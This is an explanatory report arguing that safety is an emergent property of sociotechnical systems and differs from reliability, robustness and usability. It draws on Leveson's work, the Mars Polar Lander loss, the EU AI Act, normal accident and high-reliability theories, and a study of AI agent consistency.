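# Safety as a property of whole systems, and why reliability, robustness and usability do not by themselves make an AI system safe

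## What safety, reliability, robustness and usability mean

Safety engineering deals with preventing accidents. It began with aircraft, weapons, power stations and chemical plants, later spread to hospitals, and now has a growing literature on artificial intelligence. Many people in the field hold that safety is a property of whole systems, which include the machines, the people who run them, the procedures those people follow and the organisations that write the procedures. If they are right, nobody can find out whether an AI system is safe just by measuring its reliability (how often it does what it should), robustness (how well it copes with unusual inputs) or usability (how easy people find it to use). Each of these qualities is worth having for its own sake, and people often treat a good score on one of them as evidence of safety, which it sometimes is.

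In *Safety-III*, Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses the example of a gun to show that reliability and safety are different. Someone in a desert, with nobody around for hundreds of miles, points a gun away from themselves and pulls the trigger. The gun fires, so it is reliable, and the act is safe. If the same person does this in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable, but the act is not safe. A gun that still fires after a day of blown sand is also robust. One with a light trigger and a comfortable grip is usable, but perhaps too easy to set off by accident, as Leveson remarks modern guns often are. A gunsmith could improve the gun's reliability, robustness and usability without reducing the danger in the mall, and might increase it.

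### Losses, hazards and two definitions of safety

A loss is an outcome that the people affected want to prevent, such as a death, an injury or a destroyed building. An accident is an unplanned event that causes a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when surrounding conditions are unfavourable. In one of Leveson's hospital examples, a patient receives the wrong medication. Often no harm follows, but the hospital is still in a hazardous state, because the mistake could kill someone if the patient or the drug were different. Engineers concentrate on hazards because they can usually do something about them, whereas the surrounding conditions, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug, are mostly outside their control.

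A component is any one part of a system, such as an AI model, a sensor, an operator or a rule. Safety engineers normally count operators as components and treat procedures, like pumps, as things people design. A sociotechnical system consists of the machines, software, people, procedures and organisations that together produce an outcome. Safety engineers call safety an emergent property of such a system, meaning that it depends on how the parts interact and that no part has it alone.

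Safety has two main definitions. Leveson defines it as freedom from unacceptable losses, where the stakeholders (everyone who has something to lose) decide which losses are unacceptable. The other definition is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) call this a dominant definition, especially in industry. Risk normally combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the European Union's AI Act uses the word the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*).

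Suppose the lifts in a large city make a billion trips a year and the regulator accepts one death per billion trips. The expected number of deaths is then one a year. If the deaths are independent, the chance of a year with none is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. After a year with one death, the regulator can still call the lifts safe under the risk definition, because the rate is the agreed one. Under the loss definition, the death is a loss the city wanted to avoid, and the engineers' job is to find the state that made it possible and design it out. A year with no deaths does not prove the lifts safe under either definition. Freedom from losses, taken literally, can be observed only afterwards, so anyone applying the loss definition in advance has to reason about hazards.

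Calculating a risk figure requires data. Leveson's (2003) *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* points out that data seldom exist early in a design, when engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety. Averages also hide local conditions. Her example is the chance that a bird strike brings down an aircraft, which is far higher at Midway Island than at most other places. And once an authority has accepted a level of risk, officials can come to treat that acceptance as safety itself. After a DC-10 crashed near Paris because of a faulty baggage door, an interviewer asked the head of the US aviation regulator how he could still consider the door safe, and he replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

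The loss definition also has weaknesses. Leveson herself writes that nothing is absolutely safe, and an engineer with a limited budget needs some way to decide which hazard to deal with first. For that purpose, she reintroduces likelihood as a rough judgement. Her definition also leaves open who decides what is acceptable. Fearnley and Habli observe that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists and that every such decision involves a value judgement. The same is true of losses, because both definitions use the word "unacceptable". From here on, this report uses "safety" to mean freedom from unacceptable losses, and refers to risk where a standard or a law does.

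The safety theorist Erik Hollnagel has proposed a quite different definition, called Safety-II, in which safety is a state where as many things as possible go right. Leveson objects that "going right" covers far too much. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which counts as going right, while releasing more toxic waste. The objection to the definition seems sound, but it does not apply to Hollnagel's practical advice to study ordinary successful work as well as accidents. That advice can be followed under either of the other definitions.

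Reliability is the probability that something does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep performing a task when inputs or conditions change, or when somebody deliberately disturbs them. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach their goals with a product. None of these definitions refers to harm, so whether meeting them keeps people from harm depends on what the specification, the task and the goals are. A specification that ruled out every hazard would make a reliable system safe, at least for as long as it stayed reliable, but the people who write specifications leave things out.

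### How system safety began

Engineers have not always distinguished between these terms. In a 2012 interview with MIT News, Leveson recalled that about a week into her first academic job, some thirty years earlier, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called to ask for help with a new torpedo that had fifteen microprocessors. She told him it sounded like a reliability problem, but he answered that it was a safety problem and that nobody else would help.

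The caller worked in system safety, an approach that American aerospace engineers had developed in the 1950s. Leveson's white paper reports that the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, in accidents that killed 8,547 people, including 3,822 pilots. The accidents were usually blamed on pilot error. Many flight engineers in industry thought this too simple and argued that designers had to build safety into an aircraft, just as they built in stability and strength. Pilot error also could not explain the explosions of intercontinental ballistic missiles, which had no pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles in the operational fleet exploded in their silos within eighteen months.

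One of the silo accidents arose from how the elevator, the fuel load and the test routine fitted together. Each silo had an elevator that lifted the fuelled missile to the surface for firing, and the designers had chosen its counterweights for that upward journey. They had not considered that after a test without a firing, the crew would have to lower the missile still full of fuel. On the first attempt, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet, and then the missile fell. The explosion turned a silo 40 feet across into a hole about 100 feet across. At the time, every designer, manager and engineer was responsible for safety, but no one was specifically assigned to the safety of the whole system, so problems at the boundaries between parts went unnoticed until it was too late. The accidents exposed so many deficiencies that modifying the weapon system would have cost too much, and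 the Air Force retired all of it.

System safety also addressed the limits of "fly-fix-fly", the customary method of making aircraft safer by investigating each accident, removing its cause and carrying on. This method prevents repetitions, and it has served commercial aviation well, partly because airliner designs change slowly. With nuclear weapons, waiting for the first accident was unacceptable, so the new discipline tried to identify hazards before anything was built, and it looked at people, machines and surroundings together. The Air Force published its first specification for system safety in 1962, the Defense Department required such programmes on its development contracts from 1966, and the military standard MIL-STD-882 followed in 1969. NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In this respect, AI products look more like the missile programmes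 than like airliners, because their makers may replace the underlying model several times a year, and experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

### How standards and law separate the terms

Current standards mostly keep safety separate from the other three properties, each in its own way. IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a plant. ISO/IEC 25010 lists the qualities of a good software product. ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, especially driver assistance and automated driving, and ISO 9241-11 defines usability. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The AI Act is binding law in the European Union.

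| Text | Safety | The other properties |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Freedom from unacceptable risk | "Safety integrity", the probability that a protective function works when needed, is a separate quantity |
| ISO/IEC 25010:2023 | One of nine quality characteristics, added in this edition | Reliability is another of the nine; "interaction capability" replaces the older heading "usability" |
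| ISO 21448:2022 | No unreasonable risk from a function that is inadequate although nothing has broken, or from foreseeable misuse | Malfunctions belong to a different standard, ISO 26262 |
| ISO 9241-11:2018 | Not part of the definition of usability | Usability is effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction for particular users, goals and settings |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | One characteristic of trustworthy AI: no danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | "Valid and reliable" is a separate characteristic, and includes robustness |
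| EU AI Act | Article 9: remaining risk must be acceptable | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14: human oversight, including interface tools |

The standards treat safety, reliability and robustness as distinct but connected properties. ISO 21448 shows the distinction most clearly. It is a separate standard for hazards in cars that arise without any malfunction, such as when a camera works exactly as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Elsewhere the properties overlap. Safety integrity in IEC 61508 is the reliability of one particular kind of component, and plants do become safer when their emergency shutdowns work more often. NIST's account of robustness includes a safety requirement, that a system keep potential harm low in unexpected settings.

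The distinction has legal effects in the EU's AI Act. Article 9 applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including some that come from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". They must try better design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so it largely excludes risks such as a hospital having too few nurses to check an AI system's advice.

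The European Commission's *Article 15* separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness but does not define the word. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. Usability has no article of its own. The closest is the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, which requires suitable interface tools and a way to stop the system in a safe state. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight is meant in particular for risks that persist even when the provider has met the other requirements, including Article 15, so the legislators evidently expected that an accurate and robust system might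 still endanger people.

A 2026 amendment, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also separates safety from convenience. It defines a "safety component" as one that serves to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure or malfunction endangers them. An AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience does not count, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The label matters because, according to a recital in the official version on EUR-Lex, AI built into a regulated product is high-risk when it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment. The wording seems to leave a gap. A convenience feature in a machine could work exactly as specified and still distract the operator at a bad moment. It appears to meet neither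 half of the definition, because its purpose is not to prevent harm and nothing in it has failed, yet ISO 21448 exists to address this sort of hazard.

The duties in Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not apply yet because the same amendment postponed them. According to the current text of ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

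### Which harms count as safety

Article 9 lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety, which would probably have surprised an engineer of the 1960s. Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened considerably in discussions of AI. They take the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm, such as "bullying" and "trauma", tend over time to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. They start from the traditional engineering sense of safety, which concerns harm to human health, property and the environment. In this sense, harm to health means death, bodily injury or severe psychological damage.

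Fearnley and Habli find that the meaning of safety has expanded in both of Haslam's directions, to two new kinds of harm and to milder harms. The first new kind is systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or damage to democratic institutions. The British government's AI Safety Institute, for example, counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among "safety-relevant properties". The second is existential risk, the possibility that very capable AI systems escape human control and cause extinction or an irreversible collapse. The milder harms are chiefly to mood and emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli point to researchers who now want safety tests of language models to include mental health.

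Their evidence is a set of quotations from institutes, researchers and legislation, with no count of how usage has changed over the years. It shows that the broad senses are in use, but is weaker evidence of how far they have replaced the older one. How much of this is creep also depends on which definition of safety one starts with. If safety is freedom from whatever losses the stakeholders find unacceptable, they could have included discrimination in 1960. Extinction would include a very large number of deaths, which any engineer would recognise as a loss. Existential risk differs more in being speculative and, as Fearnley and Habli say, in the added worry about losing human agency.

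They do not say whether the widening is good or bad overall. It helps by pushing developers to look for harms they would have missed and to state explicitly which ones they have dealt with. Against it, they quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained after the 2023 AI Safety Summit that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Such a broad meaning makes trade-offs hard to see. It also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety, which some researchers call safetywashing.

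The rest of this report considers the traditional kinds of loss: death, bodily injury, severe psychological injury, destroyed property and environmental damage, on any scale up to a catastrophe. It focuses on these because investigators have studied crashes, explosions and overdoses for decades, and people seldom disagree about whether a loss occurred in such cases, which makes it easier to see what caused it. Injustice and milder distress are also serious, and much of the reasoning about how parts interact would apply to them too.

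## The argument that safety emerges from interactions

The claim that safety is an emergent property rests on two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a loss occurs depends on the state of the whole system and on its surroundings.
2. All the components can meet their specifications and still leave open what state the whole system will be in.
3. So no set of component properties, taken apart from the way the components fit together, guarantees safety.

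The conclusion is that good components do not guarantee a safe system, although better components usually do make a system safer. This goes slightly further than the second premise, because components have properties that their specifications leave out. But even with a complete description of every part, including those properties, an engineer could not tell whether the finished machine would be safe without knowing how the parts were connected and in what order they would operate. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a valve. An inspector can determine its reliability on a test bench, but bench testing cannot show whether the plant around it is acceptably safe.

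### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned its antenna away from Earth as planned, entered the atmosphere and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board, whose *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) attributes the loss to the descent engines, which probably shut down while the lander was still about 40 metres above the surface. The spacecraft sent no data during the descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had "little doubt" about this one.

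The lander's three legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while it still hung from its parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over, so the software was ready to cut them as soon as any one sensor detected contact. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and, to guard against stray signals, required two positive readings in a row from the same sensor.

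Unfolding the legs also made the sensors signal briefly. JPL found that these false signals lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds in tests. A signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to span two readings, and was certain to do so at 20 milliseconds or more. Between those lengths the result depended on timing, and a 16-millisecond signal would span two readings about 60 percent of the time. When engineers later unfolded the legs of a sister craft twice in a cold vacuum chamber, at least one leg produced a signal of 25 milliseconds or longer each time.

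Two positive readings at 1,500 metres set a stored flag to "touchdown". The signal then stopped, but the software did not reset the flag. At 40 metres the radar started the final phase, and the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. It found none and marked them all as healthy. The software could now act on the flag, which still read "touchdown", so it stopped the engines. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour. One more line of code to clear the flag before each check would have prevented this, and programmers added it for the next lander.

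Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The legs behaved normally and the software met its specification, but the combination destroyed the spacecraft. According to JPL, the system requirements barred the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure that engineers later raised to 40. Engineers omitted this rule when they transferred the requirements to the software specification, so the software met its own specification but broke a system requirement. JPL calls the result a software error, which is correct by the system requirements, and Leveson says that no component failed, which is correct by the software specification. The second premise is about component specifications, so the case supports it on either description.

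Several sensible decisions led up to the loss. The software began reading the sensors early to avoid sudden jumps in processor load, which had caused trouble on other missions. Engineers saw the false signals in a leg test on 16 June 1997, and reviewers went through the touchdown code two weeks later, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the review. A 1998 test of the legs and software together might have exposed the fault, but a wiring error kept the sensors from sending signals. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not unfold the legs again. Someone testing the next lander finally discovered the fault after pressing the touchdown button too soon, letting go, and finding that the software still shut down the engines.

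### What "emergent" means

The mass of the lander is the sum of the masses of its parts, but its centre of mass also depends on how they are arranged, so moving a fuel tank shifts it. No single part has the lander's centre of mass, but engineers calculate it routinely. Safety is emergent in roughly this sense, because it depends on relations between the parts. It also depends on the surroundings, since a landing procedure that is safe at one airport may be unsafe at another. Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016) explain in *Emergent Behaviour* that the relations that matter in air transport are between people, technical systems and procedures at airlines, airports and air traffic centres.

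Some philosophers use "emergent" for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts even in principle, but safety engineers don't need a claim that strong. Leveson describes emergent properties as "irreducible", but her example is the shape of an apple, which she grants can eventually be explained in terms of the apple's cells. Her point is that the word "apple-shaped" has no use in describing a single cell. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) treats a property as emergent when it has a simple description at the level of the whole system and a needlessly complicated one at the level of the parts.

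Calling safety emergent also does not imply that accidents are unpredictable. Anyone who knew the length of the false signal, the interval between readings and how the flag behaved could have predicted the lander's crash with a simple calculation, but different people knew these things.

In the slides *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby imagines designers who have verified every component, and verified that the whole system has the properties P, Q and R that they want. The system still fails in operation because of a property S that nobody thought about. They may have missed S because expressing it takes new terms, such as "phantom traffic jam", which cannot describe a single car. Once someone has named S, engineers can often check it as they checked the others. The obstacle is incomplete foresight, which is an ordinary problem, though it may be severe in practice.

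### The argument applied to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this reasoning to AI. It treats AI systems as sociotechnical systems and concludes that design choices about the model alone cannot make them safe. One of its examples is a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla running on its Autopilot driver-assistance feature hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the car's automation could not recognise a lorry crossing its path and was not designed to, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Either weakness would have mattered less without the other, because an alert driver can brake for a lorry the car has missed, and a car that recognises crossing lorries can sometimes make up for an inattentive driver.

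Dobbe, following Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers first write down safety constraints, which are limits on behaviour that keep the system out of a hazard, and then make sure something enforces each one. The enforcer, whether a person or a program, needs a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and a reasonably accurate model of its state. The lander's software had a goal and a way to act, but a brief signal left it with a false model. In the Tesla, the automation was monitoring the road but could not recognise the lorry, and the driver, who could have, was probably not watching. Dobbe infers two constraints from the investigators' findings: something must stop drivers from disengaging for long, and the vision system must either detect such predictable obstacles or operate only where its mistakes cannot create a hazard.

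Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers treat good scores for fairness, robustness or "alignment" (doing what people intend) as if they settled whether a deployed product is safe. The "AUC" in their title is the area under the curve, a common score for how well a model sorts one kind of case from another, and the title echoes *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on cars. They consider such scores necessary but think they give little information about what happens once a model interacts with its users, their employers and other software. They also reject the idea that testing a large general-purpose model amounts to testing the whole system, because packing many functions into one component only moves the interactions inside it.

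They support this with a survey of disasters, including Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX. They find that many of the organisations involved were always in a hurry, suppressed bad news and shifted responsibility onto operators. A single clear case is enough to refute the idea that good components guarantee safety. The survey is weaker evidence that these habits cause disasters, because it does not count the organisations that had the same habits and no disaster.

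### Objections to the premises

Some things, such as nerve gas, seem dangerous in themselves, which the first premise appears to rule out. Leveson writes that statements about the safety of a valve are "meaningless" without information about where it is. Stoop, a safety consultant, argues in *Safety; a system state or property?* (2016) that engineers must take account of a technology's intrinsic hazards as well as its place in a system. System safety practice partly supports Stoop. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) lists among the most effective safety measures the replacement of hazardous materials with harmless ones, which is a change to a component.

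The reply is that "dangerous in itself" is shorthand for "dangerous in nearly every setting we are likely to meet". Nerve gas in a sealed container harms nobody, but calling it safe would require strong evidence that the seal will hold. Calling a component harmless in itself is less reliable. Insulating foam seems harmless, but in 2003 a piece of it broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and damaged the wing badly enough to destroy the shuttle and kill its crew of seven. An obviously dangerous component is therefore a good reason to call a system hazardous until someone proves otherwise, but we shouldn't conclude that a system is safe because its components seem harmless. The premise still holds, but "meaningless" is too strong. Whether an AI model can be dangerous in nearly every setting is a separate dispute.

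A more technical objection concerns the second premise. Engineers can start from a constraint on the whole system, work out what each component must do for it to hold, and write the component specifications accordingly. If every component then complies, the constraint holds. One of Leveson's examples is an automated train whose doors must not open unless it has stopped at a platform. An engineer might require three things:

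- The speed sensor signals "stopped" only when the speed is zero.
- The position sensor signals "aligned" only at a platform.
- The door controller opens the doors only when it receives both signals.

The requirements on the first three components do not quite guarantee that the doors open only when the train is at rest beside a platform, because the train might pull away between the signal and the opening. Somebody has to notice this and require a fourth component, the motor, to stay off until the doors have closed again. Leveson also gives a second constraint, that the doors must open anywhere in an emergency. This conflicts with the first constraint and needs an exception. To make either repair, the engineer has to know how the parts work together.

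Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, tried this kind of derivation on a partly self-driving vehicle. They defined mathematically which behaviours of a system are emergent and which decompose into goals for its parts, and found special cases in which even an emergent safety goal partly decomposes. They then derived goals for the important subsystems and ran monitors on both the subsystems and the whole vehicle. The subsystem monitors caught some violations of the vehicle's safety goals but missed others, in which every monitored subsystem appeared to meet its own goals. Monitoring both levels together also revealed errors that human testers might not have noticed.

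So component guarantees can at least partly guarantee the safety of the system when the specifications account for how the components are combined. This qualifies the conclusion but doesn't refute it, because the conclusion covers only properties considered apart from the combination. The method also depends on people carrying every constraint through to the right specification, which the Mars Polar Lander project failed to do. And it protects only against hazards on the original list, so Rushby's property S remains a problem.

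Another worry is that if a loss depends on the whole system, nobody in particular is responsible for it. Leveson writes that "blame is the enemy of safety", meaning that investigators should work out how the whole system contributed to a loss instead of looking for a culprit. But a manufacturer could easily use "the system failed" as an excuse. Kroll and colleagues describe responsibility being passed down in this way. A hospital asks a nurse to check a medical chatbot's advice, the chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not have, and the nurse takes the blame for not catching it.

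The systems approach's answer is to assign duties in advance. A control structure maps who or what directs each part of a system and what information comes back. With this map, every safety constraint should have somebody whose job is to enforce it. *Engineering a Safer World* requires only that responsibility be "distributed in an appropriate way throughout the sociotechnical system", preferably with company management taking it on and government stepping in where companies will not or cannot. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations should keep records linking a system's behaviour to the decisions behind it, so that investigators can find out who decided what. JPL's lessons from the lander also assign specific duties. Engineers responsible for a piece of hardware must attend reviews of the software that reads it, and systems engineers must check the software requirements against surprises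 in testing.

The worry is still partly valid after a death. Suppose six people each neglected a small duty, and any one of them could have prevented the accident. Analysing the control structure would identify all six, but it would not determine who should pay compensation or face charges. Courts need a further rule for that, because theories of emergence do not provide one.

### Whether organisations can manage complex systems safely

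If safety depends on interactions, somebody has to manage them, and researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about how far organisations can. The sociologist Charles Perrow was pessimistic. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he developed a theory now called normal accident theory, which singles out two features of a system. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In systems with both features, small failures combine and spread before operators can work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable, and that people should not build those whose accidents would be catastrophic.

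An accident can be inevitable in this sense and still be rare. A plant with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year looks very safe, but across 400 such plants over 50 years, the expected number of catastrophes is two, and the chance of at least one is about 86 percent. Perrow also explained why adding safety devices may not help. Each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

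Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's diagnosis but not his conclusion. They argue that he considered only one remedy, redundancy, which means adding backup parts and duplicate checks. Many other remedies make a system simpler. Designers can loosen the coupling between parts or add interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous combinations. They can also limit damage without foreseeing every cause, as ships do by carrying lifeboats. This seems right, but Dulac and colleagues also say that designers choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more and work more efficiently. Perrow's pessimism may therefore still hold as a prediction about what companies will choose to build, which better engineering methods do not refute.

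Researchers including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini took a more hopeful view. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters. They attributed this record to shared goals that rank safety alongside performance, authority that moves to whoever is closest to the problem, constant learning, and plenty of redundancy. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Kroll and colleagues, who cite this work with approval, see its main lesson in how such organisations cope with imperfect equipment. The organisations treat small irregularities as information, value maintenance as much as novelty, and investigate failures to improve the system. If that is correct, good organisation can make up for unreliable parts, as one would expect if safety depends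 on the whole system.

Leveson, Dulac and Marais severely criticise this research. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They answer that it is hard to think of an organisation that would not meet this standard, and that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. They also argue that the organisations studied ran fairly simple, loosely coupled systems. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote of "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, which leaves time to correct one controller's mistake. The carriers were operating in peacetime and could cancel flights in bad weather, whereas a company with a launch date may not be able to delay. The sailor only has authority to call the landing off.

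Redundancy also protects only against random failures, not shared ones. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. Leveson also thinks the word "reliability" is misleading. When an operator breaks a rule to prevent an accident, high-reliability researchers call the behaviour reliable, whereas she calls it unreliable but safe. This disagreement is partly about wording, since she and her co-authors agree that aircraft carriers have a strong safety culture that others should copy. Leveson later wrote that organisations that followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of recent decades, citing the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Those two cases do not show whether the principles helped, had no effect or made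 matters worse.

In Safety-II, Hollnagel argues that things go right and wrong for much the same reasons, and so advises studying ordinary work as well as accidents. Workers constantly adjust what they do to cope with shortages, interruptions and unclear instructions, and these adjustments usually succeed. An investigator who looks only at accidents will see a nurse's shortcut as the cause of a death and miss the many shifts on which the same shortcut kept the ward running. Accidents are also rare, so ordinary work offers far more to study. Hollnagel therefore treats people as a resource that makes a system flexible, and aims to monitor and manage variation in their performance because it can't be eliminated.

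Leveson replies that the contrast is false. She says no industry has normally practised Hollnagel's "Safety-I", in which people wait for accidents and then react. Hospitals, for example, do not wait for an outbreak before sterilising instruments. She also warns against learning from success, because it makes people overconfident and they learn only about conditions they have already met. Statistics support this warning. If a hospital performs a procedure 10,000 times without a death, the true rate could still be one death in 3,300, since a rate that high would produce such a record about 5 percent of the time. Hollnagel's followers can reply that they want to watch how people work, not just count good outcomes, and that watching may reveal a dangerous shortcut before it kills anyone. Leveson's stronger objection is that Safety-II offers no method for anticipating hazards. The two disagree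 less about the role of people than the tone of the debate suggests, because she too wants systems that leave operators room to be flexible.

Her own example of success is aviation, where she attributes a large fall in accidents to changes across the whole air transport system, many of them social and organisational. The high-reliability researchers also cite air traffic control as evidence for their view. But air traffic control has both a strong culture and a deliberately decoupled design, so it is hard to tell from its record which matters more. Dulac and colleagues say the proper test is to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, but they found no such figures, even for aircraft carriers in peacetime and wartime.

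The Mars Polar Lander does not settle the disagreement between Leveson and Perrow either. After NASA lost a companion spacecraft in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that might also destroy the lander. Before the landing, they listed a premature signal from the touchdown sensors as a possible cause of failure. The contractor explained how it had designed and tested the software, and the experts had no concerns after that. Leveson could fairly say that engineers had identified the hazard and needed only a better way of checking that it was controlled. Perrow could reply that in a system this complex, some check will always turn out to have been the wrong one.

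## Reliability, and accidents in which nothing failed

Engineers can often predict quite well how many pumps or sensors will break in a year. These predictions are much less useful against accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which the parts met their specifications.

### How engineers calculate reliability

The simplest mathematical model of reliability assumes that a component is equally likely to fail in any hour of its life, however old it is. If λ (lambda) is this constant failure rate, then NIST gives the probability that the component is still working after a time t as

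R(t) = exp(−λt)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The average time until a failure is 1/λ. Engineers call this the mean time to failure for parts they replace, and the mean time between failures for parts they repair.

A pump that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has a failure rate, λ, of 0.0001 per hour. Its chance of running for a year (8,760 hours) without failing is exp(−0.876), or about 42 percent. Only 37 percent of such pumps reach 10,000 hours, because a few long-lived ones raise the average. Mean time between failures is also different from lifespan. A manufacturer may quote a mean of a million hours, or 114 years, for a part that wears out after ten years. The figure means that if 1,000 of these parts are in service, one will fail about every 1,000 hours while the failure rate stays constant.

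When a machine needs all its parts, their failure rates add up. If each part fails about once in a million hours, a machine with 1,000 parts will fail about every 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Spare parts help. If either of two pumps can do the job and each has a 90 percent chance of lasting the year, the chance that at least one lasts is 99 percent, provided they fail independently.

Safeguards often do not fail independently. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed at least 2,000 people. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, list six kinds of safeguard there, including a gas scrubber, a flare tower and a refrigeration system. None of them worked that night. If each had been out of action one day in ten (an invented figure), independently of the others, all six would have been out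 together about one day in 2,700 years. But financial pressure had led the plant to cut maintenance, turn off the refrigeration and hire less qualified staff, so the failures had a common cause.

### What counts as a failure

A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in so short a distance. The failure rate λ counts only departures from the specification, so it does not measure how much damage a failure does, or damage that happens while every component meets its specification.

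In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that most software-related losses come from mistakes in the requirements. Better programming does not correct those mistakes, because the programmer is correctly carrying out the wrong instructions. She also writes that software does not "fail" unless the computer running it does, and that it contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, when that turns out to be unsafe. This is too strong, because programmers also make slips, and a program that departs from its specification has failed in the ordinary sense.

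A learned model, such as a large language model, has no complete specification to check it against, because nobody has written down the correct response to every input. Developers usually measure accuracy and consistency instead. Accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right, and consistency is whether it does the same thing when given the same task again.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the consistency of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. They ran each task several times, took the success rate p for that task, and averaged (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. Two agents that are both 80 percent accurate can get very different scores. An agent that completes the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time and always fails the other 20 scores 1. An agent with an 80 percent chance of completing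 each task scores 0.36, and would complete a given task five times in a row only about a third of the time. An employer could safely give the first agent its 80 tasks, but could not fully depend on the second for any task.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each of 165 general research tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the tools break at random. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but reliability rose only moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the general ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when a request was reworded.

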